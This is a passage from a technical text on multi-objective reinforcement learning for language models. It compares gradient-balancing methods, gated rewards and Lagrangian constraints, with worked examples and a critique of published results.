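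In the example, improving every objective means that conciseness rises at a rate of 1 instead of 7. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* that all the objectives to which MGDA gives positive weight improve at the same rate. An objective with a small gradient can therefore slow the rest. With gradients of (10, 0) and (0, 0.1), MGDA improves both objectives at a rate of only 0.01, although the first could improve at 100 on its own. If the second gradient were zero, the shortest vector would be zero and training would stop. This is a serious drawback when a reward is saturated or the policy has never earned it.

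### GAPO: rescaling the gradients

Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization (GAPO), the method of Li and colleagues, divides each gradient by a power of its length before looking for the shortest vector:

$$g_i' = \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|^p}, \qquad p = 1 \text{ or } 2$$

Each objective then improves in proportion to $\|g_i\|^p$. In the last example, $p = 1$ gives the direction (0.5, 0.5), which improves the first objective at a rate of 5 and the second at 0.05. Multiplying a reward by ten no longer changes the direction. But a gradient that is mostly noise now gets the same length as an informative one, much as GDPO gives every reward the same spread.

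Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness with PPO and scored it with the two reward models used in training. These are the results on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts:

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Share of responses that are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
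| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, $p = 2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

Both versions of GAPO beat MGDA on both objectives, and did so again on a second set of prompts. With GPT-4o as the judge, $p = 1$ did much better than $p = 2$, so the choice of $p$ matters more than it appears to from the reward models' scores.

Li and colleagues compute the gradients only for the model's last layer to save memory, so the guarantee that every objective improves applies only to that layer.

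A second version, P-GAPO, lets the developer set priorities through fixed weights, which it uses to add up gradients of equal length. It doesn't search for a direction that improves every objective, so an update can make one worse. In the two-parameter example, weights of 0.8 on conciseness and 0.2 on accuracy would reduce accuracy. P-GAPO did better than a fixed weighted sum of rewards in most cases when the helpfulness weight was 0.4 or 0.6, and slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8.

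### PAMA: working with advantages

He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, avoid separate gradients altogether. For $n$ objectives and $d$ parameters, the work of choosing MGDA's weights grows with $n^2 d$, or about $10^{12}$ operations for ten objectives and ten billion parameters. Their method, PAMA, replaces the length of the combined gradient with an upper bound that depends on the parameters only through a common factor. What remains is a problem about the advantages $A_i$, one for each objective:

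$$\min_{c}\ \Big(\sum_i c_i A_i\Big)^2 \quad \text{with } c_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_i c_i = 1$$

Computing the solution takes about $n$ operations. If the advantages have different signs, they can cancel, making the combined advantage zero. If all are positive, the combined advantage is the smallest of them. PAMA sets negative advantages to zero before combining them, so it reinforces good responses but never directly suppresses bad ones.

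He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point, but their derivation leaves out the average over responses. That omission matters if the formula applies to each response separately. Suppose three equally likely responses have these advantages:

| Response | Correctness | Brevity | PAMA's combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.1 | +1.0 | 0 |
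| 3 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |

Making the first two responses more likely and the third less likely would improve both averages. But PAMA's update is zero, because no response is above average on both objectives. A zero update therefore doesn't show that the policy has reached a Pareto-stationary point.

He and Maghsudi nevertheless found that PAMA scored higher and trained more steadily than a fixed weighted sum and a variant of MGDA that needs less computation. They trained GPT-2 to write long, positive film reviews, GPT-2 XL to write long, funny responses, and LLaMA-2 7B to write long, harmless ones. With GPT-2 XL, the MGDA variant's rewards fell on both objectives. All three tests rewarded longer text, which a model can often produce without giving up the other quality, so they are weak evidence about objectives that conflict.

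### Conflict handling without reward models

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, work with a different training method, direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses pairs of responses in which annotators preferred one, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. It needs no reward model or new rollouts. When there are several objectives, each has its own labels for the pairs, loss and gradient.

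Their method, RACO, starts from the developer's weighted gradient $g_0$ and adds a correction of limited size:

$$G = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\sum_i \tilde{p}_i g_i}{\|\sum_i \tilde{p}_i g_i\|}$$

The constant $c$ lies between 0 and 1. An earlier method, conflict-averse gradient descent, chooses correction weights $p_i$ that help the objective the update would otherwise treat worst. RACO caps each correction weight at the developer's weight for that objective, so $\tilde{p}_i = \min(p_i, w_i)$. If the developer's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the correction weights are 0.3 and 0.7, the cap lowers the second correction weight to 0.2, and the second objective's share of the correction falls from 70% to 40%.

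In the two-parameter example with $c = 0.4$, the whole correction goes towards accuracy:

| Weights on conciseness, accuracy | Accuracy, without correction | Accuracy, with correction | Conciseness, without correction | Conciseness, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +7.0 | +5.5 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | −2.0 | −0.2 | +13.0 | +10.3 |

RACO reduces the damage to low-priority objectives while staying close to the developer's weights, but it doesn't guarantee that every update improves every objective. Because $c$ is below 1, a small enough step always reduces the weighted loss. Chen and colleagues prove that if the full-data version converges to a point, that point is both Pareto-stationary and a stationary point of the weighted loss. RACO can therefore take a different path from a fixed weighted sum and may stop at a better point, but it will be the same kind of point.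 The proof doesn't cover the small random batches that the experiments used.

On Reddit summaries, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama3.1-8B for quality and conciseness at five weight settings. RACO gave the best Pareto front for both models. When quality had a weight of 0.8, only RACO improved conciseness as well as quality on Llama. The scores measured how strongly the model favoured the preferred summary in 2,000 held-out pairs, not the quality of the summaries it wrote. In 60% of the dataset, the better summary was the longer one. On such a pair, the two scores add up to 1, so a gain in one is an equal loss in the other. Improvement on both must therefore have come from pairs whose labels didn't conflict.

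In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained four Qwen and Gemma models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and GPT-5.1 compared the responses. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won between 53% and 77% of the comparisons against each of two other DPO-based methods. At equal weights, it won between 47% and 71%, and less than half in three of eight match-ups. They also chose a separate value of $c$ for different groups of models, from 0.4 to 0.8, which makes the method harder to use on a new model.

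### What Pareto stationarity does not guarantee

MGDA, GAPO and RACO all come with proofs about Pareto-stationary points. Although every Pareto-optimal model is Pareto-stationary if training can move its parameters freely, a Pareto-stationary model can be far from the Pareto front.

In an extreme example, Lu and Jiang trained a model for conciseness alone, and it ended up writing responses of about two tokens. Every response earned the conciseness reward, but none was correct. No change could raise the conciseness reward further, so the model was Pareto-stationary, even though a model that was just as concise and got a few answers right would dominate it.

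Even a point on the Pareto front may be a compromise that nobody wanted. MGDA doesn't accept priority weights, so a developer who cares much more about safety than brevity can't specify that preference. Chen and colleagues point out that MGDA can converge to arbitrary Pareto-stationary points. Which point it reaches depends on where it started and on the relative sizes of the gradients along the way.

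The guarantee that each update improves every objective also assumes exact gradients and very small steps. In practice, developers estimate gradients from a limited number of rollouts, and a direction that improves every objective on those rollouts may not do so on other responses or prompts.

### Nine methods compared

Lu and Jiang measured how often interference occurs with each of nine methods. Five combine rewards: equal fixed weights, the gradient-based weighting of Lu and colleagues, a Lagrangian method, smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation and PAMA. The other four, MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO, come from research on training one network for several tasks, and they combine the objectives at the level of gradients.

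The study used four models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and five with 7 to 8 billion, but did not test every method on every model. The six datasets covered mathematics (MATH-500 and GSM8K), instructions (IFEval), coding (MBPP), safety (PKU-SafeRLHF) and summarisation (XSum). For mathematics, each response received a reward of 0 or 1 for each of accuracy, clarity and conciseness. A response counted as clear if it showed steps and gave a marked final answer. The conciseness reward compared each response with earlier ones, as in the work of Lu and colleagues.

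An objective suffers interference, by their definition, if two things happen:

- It falls from its peak by more than the typical noise between evaluations and by more than 15% of its range during training.
- At least one other objective improves after that peak.

The 15% threshold was set after the results were seen. Runs trained only for accuracy lost at most 11% of their accuracy range, while the joint runs in the comparison lost 23% to 45%.

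On MATH-500, the paper compared its own method, COVER, with the nine methods on three small models. Interference affected 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that declined. Eighteen of the 19 were on two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the other was on Qwen3-1.7B with equal fixed weights. With GRPO instead of an unclipped form of REINFORCE, interference affected 21 of 30 runs, again almost all on the Qwen2.5 models.

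MGDA had the largest drop on the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model, losing 0.42 from its peak accuracy, even though it is designed to improve every objective at once. PAMA avoided interference on that model only because it failed to learn the task. These results come from single runs on a small test set. Lu and Jiang used 60% of each dataset for training and 20% for testing, or 300 and 100 problems for MATH-500.

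To check whether accuracy would have fallen anyway, they trained the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on accuracy alone, with three runs for each setting:

| Rewards used in training | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Clarity | Conciseness | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 505 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 113 |

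Joint training clearly reduced accuracy. But the developer weighted the three rewards equally, and their average is 0.77 for the joint model and 0.68 for the other model. The comparison is rough, because each run measured conciseness against its own earlier responses. Still, much of what the study counts as interference may be a trade-off that equal weights favor. Equal weights were the wrong choice if the developer thinks brevity isn't worth losing a third of the correct answers.

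Other tasks showed similar trade-offs. With equal weights, a coding model's programs shrank from 73 to 19 tokens and its pass rate fell from 0.565 to 0.424. Summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and their coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054. There was no interference on GSM8K or PKU-SafeRLHF. Interference could also affect larger models. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 fell from 0.67 to 0.51 with gradient-based weights, while Qwen3-8B's rose from 0.31 to 0.80.

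Interference can also begin before the policy's training, in a reward model that judges several qualities. Changing how the rewards are combined cannot correct the resulting errors in its scores. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, found that reward models trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together often did worse than models trained on one of them. Many neurons served both objectives, influenced the scores disproportionately, and encoded incompatible information.

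### COVER: raising a weight when covariance is low

Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, uses the covariance law as a warning signal. After each batch, it measures the covariance between each reward and the clipped advantage that drives the update, then averages this over recent steps to get $\bar{c}_m$. The developer sets a target $c_m^*$. If the average is below the target, COVER raises the weight:

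$$w_m \leftarrow w_m\, e^{\,\eta_w \max(0,\ c_m^* - \bar{c}_m)}$$

Here $\eta_w$ controls how fast the weights grow. When every covariance meets its target, the weights don't change. A weight never decreases, although its share of the total can. The method adds almost no computing time because it needs no separate gradients.

The target largely determines what COVER does. These are averages over three runs on MATH-500 with the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model:

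| Target for accuracy | Final weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Conciseness | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

A target of 0.40 raised final accuracy by about 0.08 but made answers less concise. The covariance was usually between 0.05 and 0.16, so it never reached targets of 0.20 or more, and the weight on accuracy rose at every step. With those targets, COVER behaves like a schedule that keeps shifting weight to accuracy, and a larger fixed weight might have achieved much the same. With a target of 0.15, COVER could respond to the measurements, but it didn't help.

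Results on IFEval give some evidence that the timing matters. COVER scored 0.714 on following constraints, compared with 0.676 for a run that used COVER's average weights throughout. But equal fixed weights scored 0.693, and the differences are small relative to the variation between runs.

On coding, COVER reduced the drop in pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, but conciseness fell from 0.864 to 0.720. With Qwen2.5-7B, only a target of 0.10 reliably reduced the loss of accuracy. On GSM8K, where nothing needed fixing, COVER stayed within 0.02 of equal weights on accuracy and was slightly more concise.

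COVER failed on summarisation. Coverage fell by nearly half in the first ten steps and collapsed again around step 100. COVER raised the weight on coverage at every step, but only to 35% of the total by step 10 and 40% by step 100. Coverage ended at 0.053, against 0.054 with equal weights, and faithfulness was also lower than with equal weights. Once nearly every summary is about four tokens long, coverage probably varies too little between rollouts for a larger weight to have much effect.

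Low covariance can mean that an objective is neglected, but it can also mean that the objective is already satisfied. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the harmlessness reward started at 0.999 and had almost no room to vary. COVER still raised the reward's weight at every step, until it reached about 70% of the total. This did no visible harm.

### What the covariance law leaves unexplained

The law fits some of the training curves well. On GSM8K, the covariance for accuracy averaged 0.057 while accuracy was rising and 0.009 after it levelled off. On IFEval, the helpfulness reward, which counted words up to 150, had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts and declined slightly.

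The law doesn't account for the largest declines. On MATH-500, almost no training prompts had a negative covariance for accuracy, yet test accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36. On XSum, only 2% of prompts had a negative covariance for coverage, yet coverage collapsed. Lu and Jiang's explanation is that the law describes a single step, not where training ends up. That can't be the whole explanation, because a series of small steps that each improve an objective should improve it overall. The steps could have been too large for the approximation to hold. The gap could also arise because the covariances were measured on training prompts and the declines on test prompts.

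Conflicting gradients don't explain the declines either, because the gradients for different objectives mostly had dot products that were positive or close to zero. Methods that correct such conflicts would have had little to change, which may be one reason they did no better.

To explain why models differ, Lu and Jiang turn to the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. If $V$ is the average combined score for a prompt and $V^*$ the best possible, the condition is

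$$\frac{1}{2}\|\nabla V\|^2 \ge \mu\,(V^* - V)$$

for some positive $\mu$. It means that the gradient can be small only when the score is close to its best, so training can't stall at a poor solution. They derive a value of $\mu$ that is larger when the policy already gives the best response a high probability, when that response has a high score, and when the gradients from its separate tokens reinforce each other. A model with a small $\mu$ might stall at a solution that favours the easy objectives.

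In the earlier example, the policy initially gave the best response 1% of the time, and correctness dipped to 0.64 before recovering. If it had initially given that response one time in a million, correctness would have fallen to about 0.08 before recovering, and real training would probably never have sampled the response.

This is still a hypothesis about Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, though, because Lu and Jiang didn't measure $\mu$, which takes too much computation for a language model. By their formula, even under the most favourable assumptions, $\mu$ can be positive for a 100-token response only if the policy already gives that exact response at least 17% of the time. Few models would meet that condition on a hard problem, even among those that trained well. A high $\mu$ would also help the combined score without necessarily improving each objective in it.

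Response length may be a simpler explanation. Qwen3-8B cut its responses from about 1,900 tokens to 650 and became more accurate, while the four other large models ended at about 100 tokens and became less accurate. Qwen3-1.7B lost accuracy only with equal fixed weights, when its responses shrank to about 210 tokens. Because the conciseness reward compares each response with the model's earlier ones, a model that starts with very long answers can earn it for a while by cutting repetition, but a model with shorter answers may have to start cutting its reasoning.

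## When does a condition or a constraint work better than a weight?

A weighted sum lets a model trade one objective for another at a fixed rate. If correctness has a weight of 0.75 and brevity 0.25, a model can make up for one wrong answer by shortening three others. Few people would accept that trade, because a short wrong answer is hardly more useful than a long one. Developers can instead use a gated reward, which counts only when the response has also met another objective. They can also use a constraint, which sets a level that one objective must reach while training maximises the others.

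### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

A gate multiplies one reward, $r_k$, by a switch $g$ that is either 1 or 0:

$$\tilde r_k = g\,r_k$$

Liu and colleagues set $g$ to 1 when the priority reward, $r_l$, reaches a threshold $t$, and to 0 otherwise. For the train question, $r_k$ is brevity, $r_l$ is correctness and $t$ is 1. The table compares the gate with a plain sum under GRPO, with a weight of 1 on each reward.

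| Rollout | Plain sum | Advantage | Gated sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 2 | +1.41 | 2 | +1.51 |
| Correct, long | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.30 |
| Wrong, short | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, long | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.90 |

Any weight below 1 on brevity would also rank every correct answer above every wrong one, but short wrong answers would still score higher than long wrong ones. On a hard prompt where all the rollouts are wrong, only length varies, so a small weight cancels out, as it did for the prediction reward in the household tasks. The model then learns to stop sooner on the problems it fails most often. With the gate, all the wrong answers score 0, so the rewards from that prompt have no effect.

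### Liu and colleagues' test of weights and gates

Liu and colleagues first tried to protect correctness by adjusting only the weights. In their mathematics runs with DeepSeek-R1-7B, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of overlong answers. Cutting it to 0.25 clearly raised the share on AIME under both GRPO and GDPO, but on the easier MATH benchmark it did so only under GDPO.

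Some arithmetic suggests why GDPO needed such a large cut. Suppose 8 of 16 rollouts are correct, and one of those 8 is the only overlong response in the group. Its normalised values are +1 for correctness and −3.87 for length. With a gate, the length reward goes to the 7 short correct answers, so the overlong one is no longer a rare exception and its value for length is only −0.88. These are its total advantages before GDPO's batch step:

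| Weight on length | Without a gate | With a gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.87 | +0.12 |
| 0.75 | −1.90 | +0.34 |
| 0.5 | −0.94 | +0.56 |
| 0.25 | +0.03 | +0.78 |

Training with a gate reinforces this correct answer at every weight in the table, whereas training without one discourages it until the weight falls to about 0.25.

The experiment with gates is consistent with this. When the length reward required a correct answer, the model no longer shortened its responses rapidly at the start of training, and correctness dipped only slightly before recovering. Lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily raised the share of overlong answers on both AIME and MATH. The next table gives the accuracy on each benchmark at a weight of 1, with the share of overlong answers in brackets.

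| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GRPO, gated | GDPO | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.3% (29.2%) | 53.1% (0.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |
| AMC | 82.9% (57.2%) | 83.8% (0.6%) | 82.9% (8.6%) | 84.0% (0.3%) | 85.9% (3.8%) |
| MATH | 93.6% (26.0%) | 94.1% (0.5%) | 93.2% (2.7%) | 93.9% (0.1%) | 93.9% (1.4%) |
| Minerva | 49.8% (41.8%) | 53.2% (0.2%) | 53.2% (2.5%) | 53.8% (0.1%) | 53.4% (1.0%) |
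| Olympiad | 58.2% (60.6%) | 60.2% (1.1%) | 59.1% (10.3%) | 59.7% (0.4%) | 60.8% (6.2%) |

GDPO with the gate was the only version that beat the original model on AIME. It averaged 70.3% over the five benchmarks, compared with 68.9% without the gate. Under GRPO, the average stayed at 68.3% with the gate, even though the gate allowed many more overlong answers.

The 4.6-point gain on AIME is small, amounting to less than one and a half of the competition's 30 questions a year. The gated model also wrote more long answers, which alone may have raised its score. A fair test would compare it with an ungated model whose weight on length was low enough to allow the same share of overlong answers, but Liu and colleagues didn't try a weight that low.

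Their coding experiment gated one reward but not another. A program earned the length reward only if it passed every test, but it earned a third reward for running without errors, even if its answers were wrong. Under GDPO, adding the third reward reduced the share of programs that hit errors on all four benchmarks, in one case from 13.2% to 2.5%, but it also lowered the pass rate on all four, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. Under GRPO, however, the pass rate rose on three of the four, so it's unclear how much harm the missing gate did.

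### Run logs from a search agent

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The main reward was F1, which measures how much the answer overlaps with the reference answer. Verma added a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved text and subtracted penalties for too many searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls.

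With a plain weighted sum, the training score rose to about 0.50 by step 1,000, while the share of test answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected truncation and doubled the maximum response length, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

The replacement was a gated reward:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,(\text{bonus} - \text{penalties}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

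The factor in front of the bracket is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Because the gate is smooth, partly correct answers still earn some of the bonus, so more rollouts differ in score. Verma argues for a smooth gate to keep the reward differentiable, but policy-gradient training never differentiates the reward.

This gate also removes the penalties for a completely wrong answer, which scores 0 whether the model made one search or twenty. Elsewhere in the book, for agents that fill in web forms, Verma recommends keeping checks on safety and valid actions active even when the task fails, and gating only extras such as efficiency. That rule seems better, because a failed attempt that also deleted a file should score below one that did no harm.

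Verma then tried to improve on the gated reward by normalising its five parts separately, but none of the four runs beat the original. The first failed and has no recorded score, the second was unstable and crashed, the third ran out of memory around step 213, and the fourth had learned nothing by about step 250. Verma's explanation is that the parts were correlated and that giving them all the same spread reduced the influence of correctness.

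The explanation is plausible, but these runs provide little evidence about GDPO. Verma uses the same abbreviation for the method but warns that it isn't NVIDIA's. The description includes no normalisation across the batch, and some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge without that step. Running out of memory isn't evidence about a reward, and a larger weight on correctness might have fixed the dilution.

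Logs like these are good evidence that a failure can happen, because a single run can show the training score rising while accuracy falls, as Verma recorded in detail. They are much weaker evidence about which of two methods is better. Verma calculates that detecting a 5-point difference takes about 16 runs per method, and a 2-point difference about 99. Two tests of the gated model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma does not resolve the discrepancy. This 7.7-point gap is larger than most improvements reported in papers on multi-reward training.

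### When a gate closes on everything

If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer. A gate on correctness then removes every other reward in those groups, including ones that could have helped the model learn something useful, such as how to call a tool. Verma recommends starting with supervised training, giving partial credit, or starting with easier problems. Keeping the format reward outside the gate would also help, because a model that can't produce a readable answer can't earn the correctness reward either.

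### Letting a second reward only break ties

A lexical priority is stricter than a weight. It compares responses on the most important objective first and uses the next objective only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second. A small enough bonus has the same effect when the main reward is pass-or-fail. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) describes training a model without reference answers by rewarding the answer that most of its responses agree on. A second score adjusts that reward by at most 0.05, so it can never rank a minority answer above the majority answer.

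When all the responses agree, however, only the adjustment varies. Its small weight then cancels too, according to the paper, so a tie-breaker meant to have a minor effect produces a full-sized update.

Gates have the same weakness, because they restrict only the responses that fail. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with eight correct answers, one with a slightly lower length reward. Under GDPO, that answer gets an advantage of −2.47 before the batch step, whether the difference is 0.5 or 0.01. In another group, with four correct answers that earn full length rewards and four wrong ones, each wrong answer gets only −1.87. So training can push harder against a correct answer that is a few words too long than against a wrong one.

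Researchers measured the drawbacks of gated rewards by training Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, code, instruction following and writing together, with gates like those in Meituan's recipe for LongCat-Flash. Removing all the gated rewards raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points and lowered the writing score by 5.3. Late in training, 16% of the mathematics groups contained only correct answers, so the length reward alone determined which answers were reinforced in those groups.

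CONCUR keeps the gated rewards but changes their normalised scores as little as possible to meet two conditions. A response with a higher main reward must never get a lower score on the extra one, and responses with a perfect main reward must all get the same extra score. Suppose the main reward is a rubric score and the extra one is for length, and three pieces of writing have rubric scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 and normalised length scores of −0.38, +1.13 and −0.76. The second piece has a lower rubric score than the first but a higher length score, so CONCUR replaces both length scores with their average, +0.38. The third piece has the lowest score on both, so its length score stays the same.

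On three models, CONCUR had a higher average score than seven other methods, and it also beat training without the gated rewards. For mathematics, however, the second condition defeats the purpose of a length reward. Leng and colleagues prove that, with a pass-or-fail main reward, the gated length reward only strengthens the push towards correct answers, at most doubling it. It no longer favours a short correct answer over a long one, which a developer who wants both accuracy and brevity needs it to do.

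The first condition also has a drawback, because even a tiny difference in the main reward outranks the extra reward. That is reasonable when the main reward is an exact test, but an AI judge's scores of 0.71 and 0.70 may differ only by chance.

### A constraint as a weight that adjusts itself

Sometimes a developer can't say how much safety is worth in helpfulness, but can say what level of harm is too high. Constrained training maximises the average reward $J_R$ while requiring an average cost $J_C$ to stay at or below a threshold $d$. The usual method combines the two with a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$:

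$$L = J_R - \lambda\,(J_C - d)$$

Training alternates between improving the policy with $\lambda$ held fixed and updating the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\right)$$

Suppose at most 5% of answers may be overlong, $\lambda$ starts at 0, and the step size $\eta$ is 2. If 20% are overlong, $\lambda$ rises by 2 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.30, which strengthens the length penalty. Once the share drops to 3%, $\lambda$ falls by 0.04 per update.

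For a fixed $\lambda$, $L$ is an ordinary weighted sum minus a constant. Training with the constraint therefore amounts to searching for a weight that produces the level the developer asked for. The same score can also include fixed weights. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) adds objectives with fixed preference weights to objectives with multipliers, so a developer could give brevity a weight and safety a threshold.

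Safe RLHF, published in 2024, applied this idea to language models. According to Paunova (2025), *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, the method maximises a helpfulness reward while keeping the average of a separate harmfulness cost below a limit, and the multiplier rises when the cost exceeds that limit. Paunova says it outperformed fixed reward shaping because it could adapt during training, but gives no figures.

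*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same constraint to training on preference pairs. As intended, the multiplier rose while the model's cost was above the threshold and fell afterwards. This stage took only 20 steps and started from a model already trained with $\lambda$ fixed at 2.

The threshold in that work was 1.495, in the units of a learned cost model. The developers chose it because it gave a good balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. A looser threshold made the model more helpful but less harmless. So they still chose the trade-off by trial, as they would with a weight.

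*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) makes thresholds easier to interpret by setting each cost to 1 if a response breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't. A threshold of 0.01 then means that at most 1% of responses may break the rule. The method also rescales the multipliers and the weight on the main reward to sum to one, which keeps the combined score from growing without limit. But if the model can't meet a threshold, the multiplier for that rule takes up a growing share of the total until the main reward has almost no weight.

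Their method has to normalise each reward and cost separately before applying the multipliers. GRPO normally adds them up first, which they argue upsets the balance between the reward and the constraints. Within one group the balance stays the same, because the shared denominator scales every term alike, though it does change how much each group counts. The more serious problem with adding first is that when only one cost varies in a group, its multiplier cancels out, so raising the multiplier doesn't strengthen the penalty there, as it does with separate normalisation. They report that their method kept to the constraints better and performed the main task at least as well in a simulated grid with hazards, a driving benchmark and a mathematical task.

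A gate can act much like a constraint. *AP-GRPO* (2026), a paper on reconstructing disordered speech, adds the logarithm of a gate to the reward. As the gate approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so no fixed amount of other reward can offset it. The paper also adjusts a multiplier on the gate during training and shows that the result approximates constrained training.

### Constraints that hold only on average

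The earlier example of a full explanation (A) and a bare answer (B) shows why multipliers can oscillate. A scores 1 for detail and 0 for brevity, and B scores the reverse. Suppose the developer wants as much detail as possible with an average brevity of at least 0.3. The best policy then gives A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time.

As with fixed weights, no multiplier leads directly to that mixture. The best policy always gives A when the multiplier is below 1, which raises the multiplier, and always gives B when it is above 1, which lowers it. If the policy adapts quickly, it swings between the two. It gives B in about 30% of steps, so the average over training meets the threshold, but the developer gets the last policy. Last-iterate convergence, the property in the title of *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, means the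 final policy itself settles. A strong KL penalty also helps, because it makes the policy change gradually as the multiplier moves.

Sampling noise makes the multiplier even less steady. If 1% of responses break a rule, the measured rate in a batch of 512 will typically be between about 0.6% and 1.4%, so the multiplier keeps moving even when the policy hasn't changed. Averaging the rate over several batches reduces the noise but makes the multiplier slower to respond to a real change.

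Even a policy that meets the threshold exactly may not do what the developer wanted. In the example, the average looks balanced, but 70% of users get a long explanation and 30% get none. Paunova calls Safe RLHF's constraint "hard" and recommends hard constraints for safety, but the formula limits only the average harm. A model could meet a 1% limit while giving a harmful answer to every request of one rare kind, if those requests make up no more than 1% of the total.

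A developer can set a separate limit for each kind of request, but then has to estimate each violation rate from fewer responses. A category that makes up 5% of a batch of 512 contributes about 26 responses. If 1% of responses in that category are violations, more than three quarters of batches would contain none. The multiplier would usually fall, then jump when a violation appeared.

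## How can training serve people who want different trade-offs?

A constraint can set a limit for everyone, but within that limit the commuter still wants just "80 km/h" and the pupil wants to see the working. No single set of weights suits both. Adaptive weights don't help, because they change with measurements taken during training, not with who is asking.

Suppose 60% of users want brief answers and 40% want detail. The model can give the bare answer, the full explanation, or the partial explanation from the earlier example, which scores 0.4 on both brevity and detail. Each user's satisfaction equals the response's score on whichever of the two that user wants.

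| Goal | What the model gives | Satisfaction of the 60% | Satisfaction of the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average satisfaction | Always the bare answer | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Highest satisfaction for the worst-off group | The bare answer or the full explanation, equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Personalised answers | Each group's preferred answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Maximising average satisfaction is the same as training on a weighted sum with 0.6 on brevity and 0.4 on detail, and it leaves the minority with nothing. Maximising the worst-off group's satisfaction treats the groups equally, but half of each group gets the wrong kind of answer to any given question. If both groups rated the partial explanation 0.7 instead of 0.4, the model would give it to everyone under either goal, so disagreement matters most when the compromise is poor. Personalising does best here, but the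 model has to know what each user wants.

### What comparisons leave out

Developers usually see which response people choose, not how satisfied they are with it. Suppose the 60% hardly mind detail and would rate the full explanation 0.8 and the bare answer 1, while the 40% still rate the full explanation 1 and the bare answer 0. Average satisfaction is now 0.88 for the full explanation and 0.6 for the bare answer, but the bare answer would win a vote.

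*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss as the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average that a method achieves. This ratio, called distortion, is 0.88/0.6, or about 1.5, in the example. The paper assumes that each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, with differences in satisfaction multiplied by a constant $\beta$ (not the KL coefficient). A low $\beta$ means noisy choices, which can be useful because people who hardly care choose almost at random. At $\beta = 1$, the full explanation wins 56% of all comparisons, but at $\beta = 10$, where people choose more consistently, the bare answer wins 53%.

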